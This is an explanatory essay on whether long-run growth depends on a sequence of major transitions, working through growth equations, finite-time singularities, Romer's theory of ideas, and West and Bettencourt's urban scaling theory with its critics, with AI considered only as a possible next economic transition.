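# Does long-run growth depend on a series of major transitions, and could artificial intelligence be the next one?

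## What the question asks

Long-run growth is the expansion of an economy, a population, a city or a living lineage over centuries or longer. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) estimates that world output was about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and about $74 trillion in 2019. Most of the increase came late. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

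The economy grew much faster after the start of farming, some ten thousand years ago, and again after the industrial revolution, which began in eighteenth-century Britain. These are the standard examples of a transition, meaning a change in how a system grows that is large enough to alter its growth rate or remove a limit on its size, and short compared with the periods before and after. Some theorists hold that a growing system needs repeated transitions and stalls or collapses if the next one doesn't come. Others think the transitions happened but growth never depended on them, and still others think the apparent jumps are fluctuations in a smooth acceleration. Artificial intelligence is a candidate for the next transition.

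### Four shapes of growth

The simplest way to tell kinds of growth apart is to compare how long each doubling takes. The table gives these times in years for four quantities that all start at size 1 and reach size 2 after ten years.

| Growth | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling at 10 | 10 | 12 | 22 | never |
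| Hyperbolic | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the percentage rate falls as the total rises. It may describe technical progress better than economists usually assume. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but only 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled. In most of the 23 countries in their main sample, the linear model also forecast TFP better than the exponential one, whose ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger.

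Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. It arises when the mechanism of growth stays the same at every size, according to *The flywheel*, a chapter of Jason Crawford's book published by Roots of Progress. A savings account, for example, earns the same return on each dollar however many dollars it holds. S-shaped growth starts nearly exponential and then slows towards a ceiling, as when a population runs short of food. Garrett (2012), in *Modes of growth in dynamic systems*, derives both S-shaped and faster-than-exponential growth from a single account of material and energy flows. Growth is faster than exponential when the available resources expand very rapidly.

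In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of them fits into twenty years, because the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never passes 20. Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth are all open-ended, meaning that nothing in their own dynamics sets a ceiling.

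Income per person cannot have grown at the modern rate for the last thousand years. *The flywheel* repeats a calculation by the economist Paul Romer that shows why. If income per person had always grown at 2% a year and reached $40,000 in the year 2000, it would have been $0.0001 in the year 1000, too little to survive on. The growth rate must therefore have risen at some point, even if the historical estimates are poor. The calculation does not show whether it rose smoothly or in steps.

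### An equation for acceleration

One equation covers three of these shapes. In the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the system, t is time, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B = 0, the growth rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential. If B = −1, the system adds a fixed amount s each year, which is linear growth. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The hyperbolic row of the table has B = 1. (An S-shaped curve needs an extra term for the ceiling.)

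For a system that starts at size y0, the solution is

y = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

With B above 0, the bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t_c = y0^(−B)/(sB), when y becomes infinite. Since s·y0^B is the starting growth rate, the time left at the start is 1/(B × starting growth rate).

If an economy of size 1 initially grows at 1% a year and B = 0.5, the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years. After 100 years the economy has size 4 and grows at 2% a year. After 150 years it has size 16 and grows at 4%, and after 175 years it has size 64 and grows at 8%. One year before the end, its size is 40,000. An economy that kept growing at 1% a year would have grown only about sevenfold over the 200 years.

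Some historical estimates are fairly close to these numbers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that, in a series of estimates of world output, doubling the economy multiplied its yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. But AI Impacts also finds that growth fell well behind this trend during the twentieth century.

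No real economy can become infinite, so growth must stop following the equation by t_c, the date of its finite-time singularity. The equation contains no information about what will change. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the singularity in their own fit as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. On that reading, even perfectly smooth acceleration leads to a transition, even if only to slower growth.

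### Why ideas can drive growth

Roodman explains a value of B above zero by a property of ideas that Romer (1990) put at the centre of growth theory in *Endogenous Technological Change*. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't get in the way of another's, as it does with most goods. Romer compares the ability to add with a design. The ability to add belongs to one person, who cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of firms can use it at the same time.

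In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, its two factories would produce three times the original storage capacity. In symbols, with A for ideas and X for everything else, F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), and therefore F(2A, 2X) is more than 2F(A, X). Doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

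Charles Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer* why this makes income per person depend on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while one new idea, such as the first spreadsheet program, can do the same for any number of workers. A larger economy can also support more people who look for ideas, and their ideas make the economy larger still.

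That feedback loop does not determine the value of B. The loop weakens if each new idea is harder to find than the last, and in Romer's model growth settles at a constant rate that depends on the amount of human capital. The argument also does not require ideas to come in bursts. In Jones's account, sustained growth in living standards requires only that the stock of ideas and the number of people producing them keep growing, and a steady supply of small improvements would be enough to keep the stock growing. Anyone who thinks transitions are necessary has to assume a limit that small improvements cannot overcome.

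### Needed, past or possible

People who say that growth "depends on" transitions can mean different things. The most alarming version is that a growing system collapses without them. The physicist Geoffrey West, who argues from how cities change with size, says in Scientific American's *Why Innovation Won't Defuse the Population Bomb* that "unbounded, exponential growth requires accelerating cycles of innovation to avoid collapse."

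A milder version is that without transitions people still get richer, but the growth rate falls. The evidence for linear growth in TFP fits this version fairly well. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon find that the yearly increment to US TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and 1950 and then stayed about the same. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, places earlier increases in the increment around 1650 and 1830. On these figures, TFP kept growing during the long gaps between increases, but its percentage growth rate drifted down until the next increase raised it again.

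Transitions may also have happened without being necessary for long-run growth. When Roodman plots world output with both size and time on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a single straight line, and the farming and industrial revolutions shrink to what he calls "gentle undulations". The graph cannot show whether output would have followed that line anyway or did so only because the revolutions came when they did.

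The last claim is that another transition is possible. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) suggests that some ways of growing may be unavailable until an economy passes a certain size or density, or until some key technology becomes cheap enough. A faster way of growing could therefore become available once the economy is larger than it is today. Hanson also accepts that the economy may be close to fundamental limits.

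These claims need different evidence. Researchers can check whether past growth came in steps against historical data, though the early data are poor. Whether long-run growth needs major transitions is much harder to test, because the world economy has only one history and nobody can rerun it without farming. Those who argue that transitions are necessary therefore rely on mathematical models, or on cases that come in large numbers, such as cities and biological lineages. The claims are also more independent than they look. Growth may need a transition that never arrives, in which case it would end. And artificial intelligence could start a faster phase of growth even if no earlier transition was necessary.

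### Three sizes of transition

The word "transition" also covers changes of very different sizes. The smallest is a general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Such a technology can transform daily life without changing the growth rate. By Roodman's figures, US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a period that includes railways, electric power and computers. It would be hard to tell from the growth rate alone when each of them arrived. Growth might have slowed without them, which is the milder claim about necessity.

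A new growth mode is a larger change. A growth mode is a long period with a roughly constant doubling time, such as the farming or industrial era, and the move to a new one raises the growth rate and keeps it higher. Crawford's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025), a later chapter of the same book, divides history into three ages with very different growth in world output: under 0.01% a year in the stone age, under 1% in the age of farming, and between 1% and 10% since industry took over. If the pattern holds, he argues, a fourth age would bring sustained growth of 10% a year or more. At 10%, the economy would double about every seven years.

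The largest change is growth that keeps accelerating instead of settling at a new rate, as in the equation with B above zero. Crawford expects his fourth age to turn into this kind of growth, with acceleration continuing until technology is as good as the laws of physics allow. The economy would then grow exponentially for as long as it could accumulate capital.

The largest of these can be the hardest to recognise over a few decades. Compare three economies that are all growing at 2% a year today. The first keeps that rate thanks to a series of general-purpose technologies, and in fifty years it is 2.7 times as large. The second moves at once to a 10% growth mode and is more than 100 times as large after fifty years. The third follows the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5. After fifty years it is only four times as large and is growing at 4%, which an observer might easily attribute to a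 good run of inventions, but its equation reaches infinity fifty years after that.

### The choice of time scale

Crawford says that growth looks smooth over thousands of years but, close up, consists of separate improvements. Some are small, such as a new machine tool, others are as large as electric power, and a very few reorganise all production. On this view, whether growth is smooth or stepped depends partly on how closely one looks.

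The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose that history is a series of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last, and that the economy doubles about as many times in each. Each mode would then be shorter than the one before, and if the series never ended, all the modes would fit into a finite time, like the doublings in the last row of the table. Roodman points out that Hanson's model would therefore reach a singularity if its sequence of modes went on forever, even though it contains only exponential terms. Viewed over a long enough period, a series of ever-shorter modes is hard to tell from a hyperbolic curve. The difference matters a good deal to anyone living during one of the modes, because each mode offers a long stretch of steady growth that a hyperbolic curve lacks.

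Whether a transition counts as short also depends on the time scale. Farming spread at about one kilometre a year, by Crawford's account, and horses still did most of the ploughing two centuries after the steam engine appeared in the early 1700s. The industrial revolution was gradual to those who lived through it. It looks like a sharp break on a chart of the last two thousand years, and like a ripple on Roodman's logarithmic chart of twelve thousand years. It took little time compared with the thousands of years of farming before it. It is less clear that it was short compared with the period that followed, which has lasted only about two centuries. In Hanson's preferred fit, industry's contribution to world output overtakes that of the older modes only around 2020.

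## The argument that growth needs ever more frequent innovation

West's warning about collapse comes from a theory that he and four colleagues built on data about cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) measured how wages, patents, roads and other features of a city vary with its population. They then put the results into an equation for growth, and concluded that a growing city needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals to avoid stagnation or collapse. Because this claim rests on a mechanism, it can be checked step by step.

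### What changes as cities get bigger

The data follow a scaling law:

Y = Y0·N^β

Here N is a city's population, Y is a total for the whole city, such as its wages or road surface, Y0 is a constant, and β is the scaling exponent. If β = 1, a city with twice as many people has twice the total. If β is above 1 (superlinear scaling), it has more than twice the total, and so more per person. If β is below 1 (sublinear scaling), it has less per person.

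Bettencourt and colleagues studied whole systems of cities rather than selected examples, covering up to 361 metropolitan areas in the United States, 295 cities in China and 196 in the European Union. Where they could, they defined a city by its labour market, which includes the suburbs many people commute from. The table gives some of their exponents and what each implies for a city twice the size.

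| Quantity | Place and year | β | Total in a city twice as large | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 2.41 times | +21% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 2.23 times | +12% |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 2.22 times | +11% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 2.17 times | +9% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 | 2 times | none |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 1.78 times | −11% |
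| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | 1.71 times | −15% |

Homes, jobs, household water use and other individual needs rise in proportion to a city's population. Infrastructure rises more slowly, because people in a large city share more of it. Quantities that depend on contact between people rise faster than population, usually with an exponent β between 1.1 and 1.3. These include wages and inventions, but also crime and disease (new AIDS cases in US cities had an exponent of 1.23). The proposed explanation is that people in larger cities interact more, so knowledge and infections spread more easily.

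The American estimates are quite precise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.09 to 1.13 for wages and 1.25 to 1.29 for patents. Other estimates are much less precise. The exponent for GDP in European cities is 1.26, but its interval runs from 1.09 to 1.46, and the exponent for roads comes from only 29 German cities. In *The Universal Laws of Growth and Pace*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, West (2017) summarizes these results as a 15% gain in innovation with each doubling of a city's size. But an exponent of 1.15 gives 11% more per person with each doubling, and the measured exponent for patents gives 21% more.

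### Why animals stop growing

Animals scale the other way. In the 1930s the biologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses to stay alive, is proportional to its mass to the power 3/4. An animal with twice the mass needs 1.68 times the energy, or 16% less per gram. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies to every cell.

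Larger animals also live more slowly, because each gram of their bodies gets less energy. The theory predicts that lifespans and times to maturity rise as mass to the power 1/4. West compares a 2-gram shrew, which lives for 14 months, with a 200-million-gram blue whale, which lives for about 100 years. The whale is 100 million times as heavy, so the rule predicts that it will live 100 times as long, but the actual ratio is about 86.

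The 3/4 power also limits size. West explains in *What Can Blue Whales Shrews and Megacities Tell Us About Energy Systems*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, that an organism spends energy on maintenance first and grows with what is left. The energy needed for maintenance rises in proportion to the number of cells, but the energy supply rises more slowly. An animal at a sixteenth of its adult mass takes in twice the energy it needs for maintenance. At half its adult mass it takes in only 19% more, and at full size nothing is left for growth.

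Wages and output per person rise with city size, so the surplus can rise too. The pace of life should also quicken, and some evidence suggests that it does. Across cities worldwide, walking speed rises as population to the power 0.09, so people walk about 23% faster in a city ten times as large.

### The growth equation

Bettencourt and colleagues give cities the same kind of budget as an organism. If it takes R units of resources a year to maintain one person and E units to add one, then

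Y = R·N + E·dN/dt

Replacing Y with Y0·N^β and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

Dividing by N gives the growth rate, (Y0·N^(β−1) − R)/E. The first term in the bracket is the city's resources per person, and R is the amount it needs per person to keep its population constant.

If β is below 1, resources per person fall as the city grows, until they just cover maintenance. The population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals grow this way, and so would a city that relied entirely on economies of scale. If β = 1, resources per person stay the same, and the population grows exponentially at the rate (Y0 − R)/E.

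If β is above 1, resources per person rise with size, and growth is hyperbolic. Apart from the maintenance term, this is Roodman's equation with β = 1 + B. The time left until the singularity, called the critical time, is

t_c = −E/((β−1)·R) × ln(1 − (R/Y0)·N(0)^(1−β))

where N(0) is the starting population. The formula applies only if the city starts above a break-even size of (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)), where its resources exactly cover maintenance. A smaller city shrinks.

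### Collapse and reset

Well before the critical time, a superlinear city would need more food, energy and space than its surroundings can supply. Such a shortage acts like a fall in Y0 in the equation, which raises the break-even size. Once the break-even size exceeds the city's size, resources no longer cover maintenance and the population starts to fall.

The theory predicts that a city with β above 1 will then collapse rather than settle at a smaller size. As people leave or die, those who remain each produce less while their needs stay the same, so the shortfall widens and causes further decline. The equation has no stable plateau for such a city. A sublinear system would level off, because when its numbers fall there is more for each of those who remain.

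Growth can continue if there is a reset, an innovation that changes the parameters of the equation and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a larger population than the last, so its critical time is shorter. Bettencourt and colleagues infer that the time between resets shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β−1). On their theory, cities can grow without limit, but only if major innovations arrive faster and faster.

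A reset has to both protect the city from collapse and postpone the singularity. Innovation that only made people more productive would raise Y0, which protects the city from collapse but also speeds up growth and brings the singularity closer. To postpone the singularity, something must also slow growth, such as children needing a longer education, which raises the resources required to add each person. If E, R, Y0 and β all stayed the same, the city would remain on its old curve and the date of the singularity would not change.

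The equation alone doesn't establish that innovations must come ever more often, because that conclusion also requires an assumption about how large each reset is. The intervals shrink as 1/N^(β−1) only if the ratios between E, R and Y0 are about the same in every cycle, but a reset that postpones the singularity must change at least one of those ratios. If each reset sufficiently increased the resources needed to add a person, the intervals could stay constant.

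### How long a city has

Two simplifications turn the critical time into a number. The first replaces the logarithm with an approximation that works when the city's resources are large compared with its maintenance. The second sets R/Y0 to 1, meaning that a person living alone would produce just enough to survive. The formula becomes

t_c ≈ (E/R) / ((β−1)·N(0)^(β−1))

The ratio E/R is roughly the time a person takes to become productive, which Bettencourt and colleagues put at about 20 years. For a city of one million people with β = 1.1, the critical time is 20/(0.1 × 3.98), or about 50 years. It falls to about 40 years for a city of ten million with the same exponent, and to about 6 years for a city of one million with β = 1.2.

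The critical time depends far more on β than on the size of the city. Multiplying the population by ten cuts the critical time by a fifth, while raising β by 0.1 cuts it by almost nine-tenths. The data don't point to one value of β. For a city of a million, the critical time is about 32 years using the exponent for US wages and less than two years using the exponent for patents.

The assumption about R/Y0 also matters. It implies that a city of a million with β = 1.1 produces four times what it needs for maintenance and starts out growing at 15% a year, or 74% a year with β = 1.2. Hardly any real city of that size grows so fast. If the city instead starts at 2% a year, and E/R is still 20 years, the full formula gives a critical time of about 250 years for β = 1.1 and about 125 years for β = 1.2. The "few decades" that the 2007 paper gives for a typical large city are therefore at best a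 rough order of magnitude, and the critical time for a city growing at an ordinary pace could be centuries.

The time between innovations also shortens slowly. If β = 1.1 and nothing else changes between cycles, a city must grow about a thousandfold before that time halves. At β = 1.15, it must grow about a hundredfold.

### What the argument takes for granted

The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same date, but the equation describes how one city grows over time. Using the exponents this way assumes that a town of 100,000 that grows to a million will come to resemble today's cities of a million. It might not, because large cities may differ from small ones for reasons other than their size.

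The 2007 paper's one piece of evidence on this comes from New York City, whose population growth went through several periods of acceleration, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns in between. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated the critical time for each period and compared it with the population at the start. Their formula fitted well with β = 1.09, close to the exponents of 1.08 for bank deposits and 1.12 for wages from their comparison of US cities. This agreement suggests that comparisons between cities can reveal something about the history of a single city.

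The evidence still comes from only one city, and the effect is small. With β = 1.09, a hundredfold rise in population shortens the critical time by about a third, and a few irregular periods of growth could easily produce that by chance. The fit also uses only population figures, in which immigration or a new bridge might look the same as an innovation, so it can't show that an innovation ended each slowdown.

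The argument also assumes that resources are finite, which few people would dispute. In the William Blair interview, West gives the example of a Los Angeles twice its present size, which would need freeways with 18 or 20 lanes. But he adds that cities adapt by breaking up into semi-autonomous parts. If they do so gradually, they may slow down without either a collapse or a major innovation.

The weakest premise is that nothing else changes smoothly. Between resets, the equation holds R, E and Y0 fixed, so it assumes that a person in a large city needs no more resources to maintain than one in a small town. Bettencourt and colleagues' own data suggest otherwise, because housing costs rise with city size about as fast as average wealth does. If R and E both rose in proportion to N^(β−1), they would exactly cancel the advantage of size, and growth would be exponential, with no singularity. It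 would still eventually run into finite resources, but innovations would not have to come faster and faster.

Maintenance has not stayed fixed over the long run. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, West says that a hunter-gatherer runs on 200 to 300 watts, while an American uses about 11,000, roughly forty times as much, counting cars, buildings and everything else. Some of that rise may have come in jumps, with coal or the car, but people also gradually spend more on themselves as they get richer. The equation shows that something must change before the critical time. Many small changes would satisfy it as well as a few major ones, so it gives no reason to think that major transitions are necessary.

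### From cities to civilisation

The 2007 paper suggested that its conclusions very likely applied to other social organisations, including companies. West later found that companies behave more like animals than like cities. In his 2017 talk, he reports that their sales, profits and assets scale sublinearly, and that the average publicly traded company lasts ten years. A theory that works for cities may not work for other human systems, so it needs to be tested separately on each.

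West makes the largest extension of the argument, to the whole of civilisation, in *Scale* (2017), his book on growth in organisms, cities and companies. According to Physics World's review of the book, *The one scale that rules them all*, West describes shrinking gaps between major shifts. Thousands of years may have passed between the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, but only two decades passed between the computer age and the information age, and West expects another major shift within 20 to 30 years. Physics Today's review, *An intriguing take on complexity*, lists printing, electricity, the telephone and the smartphone among the innovations, and notes that West draws on Johansen and Sornette's work on a singularity in world population.

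Geoffrey West put the claim most strongly in *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, a 2020 podcast from the Santa Fe Institute, which he once led. He calls it almost a theorem that a society wanting open-ended growth must keep reinventing itself, faster each time. He compares this to jumping between treadmills, each accelerating faster than the last. Eventually people would have to invent something as important as the internet every eight months, then every six, which he considers absurd. He therefore thinks technological innovation can only postpone a collapse.

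The urban exponents are hard to apply to the world because total output depends on how people are divided among cities. If a city's output scales with its population at β = 1.15, one city of ten million produces about 14 times as much as a city of one million, but ten separate cities of one million produce only ten times as much. World output therefore rises superlinearly only if cities get larger, or if people interact across them as they do within them. West accepts the underlying point when he tells The Great Simplification that New York would produce fewer ideas if it were split into a hundred cities the size of Santa Fe. Asked how the theory applies to the global economy, he says the work has barely begun. He has written equations for the whole planet and reports that they agree well with data going back to the 1950s, though he calls the data crude.

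The historical gaps between major innovations don't match the urban exponents either. World population has risen about 2,000-fold from Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE. With β = 1.15 and the other parameters unchanged, that should have shortened the gaps by a factor of about three. In West's examples, they shrink from thousands of years to two decades, a factor of at least a hundred. Measuring size by output instead of population raises the predicted factor only to about five, though Roodman's B of 0.55 would raise it to several hundred. If history has sped up as much as West says, the cause must be much stronger than the advantage large cities have over small ones, or the parameters must have changed a great deal.

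His dates are imprecise too. In the 2020 interview he gives gaps of 20 to 40 years between mainframe computers and laptops, and 15 between laptops and information technology, then admits he is making the numbers up. He also lists the Industrial Revolution, which began a new growth mode, beside the telephone and the car, which are general-purpose technologies at most. Without a rule for what counts as a major innovation, a list can show shorter gaps simply because people remember recent inventions in more detail.

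West told the Santa Fe Institute podcast that the argument had made him despondent until he noticed that he was treating innovation as if it meant new technology. He finds hope in the possibility that a reset could also be cultural, and suggests that such a reset might even remove the desire for endless growth. He doesn't know whether a society can keep producing new ideas and high living standards without growing. In his equation, the singularity and the need for further resets would disappear if people stopped turning their surplus into more growth.

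Artificial intelligence has no special place in this theory. In 2020 West named driverless cars as a possible next shift, but he didn't mention artificial intelligence then, in the 2024 interview or in the William Blair one. His case for a singularity relied on the rising pace of innovation, whatever the cause. The physicist Sean Carroll says in *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (Preposterous Universe, 2024), an episode of his podcast, that it did not rely on any view of what artificial intelligence is or might do.

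If artificial intelligence were the next reset, under the theory it would start another cycle, as the earlier resets did, and the next innovation would have to come even sooner. But the theory attributes superlinear growth to contact between people and measures size by population. Software that produced ideas without people meeting would break the link between population and innovation on which the exponents depend, and the urban data include no such case from which to estimate a new β.

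## Objections to the scaling argument

Critics of the urban theory have mostly attacked its exponent, β. Their results weaken the argument less than one might expect, because several find that output rises faster with city size than the theory predicts. The argument's weaker points are its assumptions that the resources needed to maintain and add people stay fixed as a city gets richer, and that an equation that fits real cities still holds at sizes no city has reached.

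### Following one city over time

The theory compares different cities at one date and treats the result as a law for how a single city grows. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this assumption using annual data on the time drivers lost to congestion in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. When they pooled all the cities and years, total delay rose with the number of car commuters to the power 1.36. Few individual cities followed that curve. In 31 of them, delay grew as a power law, but the average exponent was 2.46, and only two had exponents below 1.5. About 40% of the cities went through two phases, usually a steep one (average exponent 5.35) and then a much flatter one (1.32). The rest had no pattern in common.

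A city's history mattered as well as its size. In Birmingham, Alabama, delay per driver rose until 1998 and then hardly changed, perhaps because each commuter had begun to drive slightly less. Depersin and Barthelemy also point out that central Paris had about a million inhabitants in 1840, as Phoenix did in 1990. Despite their similar populations, the later development of one city would be a poor guide to that of the other.

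Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, objects that traffic is a poor test because transport policy and commuting habits affect it independently of city size. He uses wages instead, following 1.12 million Swedish-born men in 73 labour markets from 1990 to 2012. His exponents are for the wage per worker, so any value above 0 means that total wages scale superlinearly with city size.

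| Comparison | Exponent | Wage per worker if the city doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Across cities, 1990 | 0.027 | +2% |
| Across cities, 2012 | 0.039 | +3% |
| Within cities, no controls | 0.819 | +76% |
| Within cities, allowing for GDP per person and education | 0.191 | +14% |
| Within cities, also allowing for each man's career | 0.094 | +7% |

Swedish wages rose for many reasons while the cities grew, and the exponent within cities shrinks as Keuschnigg controls for more of these reasons. Even with all his controls, it is more than twice as large as the exponent across cities. A larger β brings the singularity closer, so on this evidence alone the 2007 theory puts it too far in the future.

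The gap is wider still in the United States. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, examined wages in 363 metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015. The exponent across cities was about 1.13, but the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5. Most of that difference probably has little to do with size. If Y0, the constant in the scaling law, grows over time for other reasons, then roughly

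exponent within a city = β + (yearly growth of Y0) / (yearly growth of population)

With β = 1.13 and a 3% trend in Y0, the result is 4.13 if the population grows at 1% and about 31 if it grows at only 0.1%.

Bettencourt and several colleagues answered their critics in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time* (2020). According to Marquis and Barthelemy, the reply shows that an exponent measured over time within one city mixes the effect of size with the trend in Y0, and becomes unstable when the population barely changes. Bettencourt and his colleagues therefore treat the scaling across cities as the basic law and derive each city's history from it. Some Brazilian evidence supports them. In *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (2020), Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues compared the two kinds of exponent in more than 5,000 cities. After they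 removed the national trend, the exponents for GDP within cities clustered around the exponent across cities, but those for the length of the water network did not.

Marquis and Barthelemy object that a comparison across cities can mislead even without a trend. For example, a town of 100,000 and a city of a million might each keep its own density as it grows, with the city twice as dense as the town. Within each place, built-up area would rise in proportion to population, an exponent of 1. But the city has ten times the people on five times the land, so comparing the two places gives an exponent of 0.7. Similarly, in their data on 19 real cities, area grows roughly in proportion to population within each city, while the exponent across cities is between 0.5 and 0.7. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, also found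 that the built-up area of individual cities usually departs from the cross-city law.

Removing the trend when measuring β is right for the growth argument, because it concerns the effect of size alone. But the trend then has to go back into the growth equation, which holds Y0 fixed between resets. The number of workers in Keuschnigg's sample grew 2.45-fold over the period, and their average wage grew 1.66-fold. With an exponent of 0.094, the increase in size would explain a wage rise of only about 9%. Nearly all the rest came from changes that the urban equation leaves out.

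Migration also weakens the argument, because part of the large-city advantage comes from who moves there. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, asked how much of the advantage comes from contact between people, as the theory assumes. In their Swedish data, total wages scale with population with an exponent of 1.082, which is 0.082 above proportional scaling. But people who leave small places for larger ones have 1.8 more years of education than those who stay, and they do better on cognitive tests. Comparing employed men with similar education, experience, test scores and kinds of work reduces the 0.082 to 0.028. A second method, which compares the later wages of men who moved to a larger labour market with what they would probably have earned at home, gives 0.050. Contact between people therefore explains between 34% and 61% of the effect.

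A large city can get richer by drawing talented people out of small towns, but cities cannot all gain this way at one another's expense. If only the part of the exponent due to contact between people counts, the shortcut from the 2007 paper gives a city of a million people a critical time of roughly 200 to 500 years, compared with about 80 years for the full exponent.

### Where a city ends, and which curve fits

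The exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundary (Arcaute and colleagues, 2015, cited by Marquis and Barthelemy). Depersin and Barthelemy describe a French example, covering some 5,000 cities, in which manufacturing jobs rise faster than population if a city means an official "urban unit" but more slowly if it means a metropolitan area. *Evolution of urban scaling* (Meirelles, Rodrigues Neto and colleagues, 2018) covers 60 or more measures in Brazil, where exponents were hard to estimate because municipal boundaries follow local politics.

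Bettencourt answers that only one kind of boundary is right. In a July 2026 interview with Carroll, he defined a city as the area within which people commute and mix, which would favour the metropolitan figures. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) had stated the boldest version of the theory, that the same scaling holds in every urban system at all times. Bettencourt told Carroll that the exponents are very robust, but he allowed for some exceptions: Chinese data are rough before about 2000, the British exponent is uncertain because London is so dominant, and Roman cities scale somewhat differently. For the Aztecs, who had no money in the modern sense, his colleague Scott Ortman used monument construction as a stand-in for output and found that it too rises faster than population.

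Other objections are statistical. Depersin and Barthelemy report that one re-analysis of GDP and income did not distinguish a power law from other curves, and that another found a straight line fitted better. A third did not rule out β = 1 for many supposedly superlinear quantities, and its results depended heavily on assumptions about random variation. Marquis and Barthelemy cite Shalizi (2011) and Leitão and colleagues (2016) for a similar warning that an exponent slightly above 1 need not mean that cities grow nonlinearly.

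Such small differences matter because the growth equation has a singularity only if β is above 1. If β is 1.03, the shortcut puts the singularity more than 400 years away for a city of a million people.

The shape of the curve matters just as much. Suppose that resources per person rise with the logarithm of population instead of a power of it. A logarithmic curve can match an exponent of 1.12 at both 100,000 and ten million inhabitants, and the two curves never differ by more than about 4% between those sizes. Under the logarithmic curve, growth would still accelerate for ever, with the logarithm of the population growing exponentially, but the population would be finite at every date. The singularity therefore depends on how cities would behave far beyond their present sizes, which data on existing cities can hardly settle.

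### Costs that rise with size

Bettencourt now explains the exponents by a balance between the benefits and costs of city life. He asked Carroll to picture a circular city with N people and area A. The number of people a resident meets is proportional to density, N/A. The cost of getting around is proportional to the radius, and so to A^(1/2). If benefit and cost balance, N/A is proportional to A^(1/2), so A is proportional to N^(2/3). Density is then proportional to N^(1/3), and total contact between people, which is N times the density, is proportional to N^(4/3).

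Without streets, a growing city would eventually become too congested to move through, so cities set land aside for movement and build faster roads for longer trips. This lowers the cost of travel and reduces the exponent from 4/3 to 7/6, or about 1.17, which is fairly close to the 1.13 for American wages.

Bettencourt says that people in larger cities earn more but also spend more, so they roughly break even. He thinks this balance allows cities to keep growing. The 2007 growth equation has no such balance, because it keeps the costs of maintaining and adding a person fixed. If people in large cities only break even, growth need not accelerate towards a singularity.

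Bettencourt didn't mention the singularity in the interview, or any need for innovation to come ever faster. He did call cities open-ended, meaning that a city can outlast its buildings and inhabitants. An interview for a general audience needn't cover every result, so the omission doesn't mean he has retracted the claim. But the failures he described are milder than the collapse in the 2007 paper. People keep to their own part of town when travel costs too much, as in Los Angeles, and traffic jams when a city becomes too dense for its streets.

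He also said that similar networks on the internet have an exponent closer to 2. With that exponent, the 2007 shortcut implies that an online community of a million people would become infinite in about ten minutes. This absurd result comes from assuming that a network turns its output into new members, using a fixed amount of output per member. The same assumption gives less absurd numbers for cities, but it is no better supported there.

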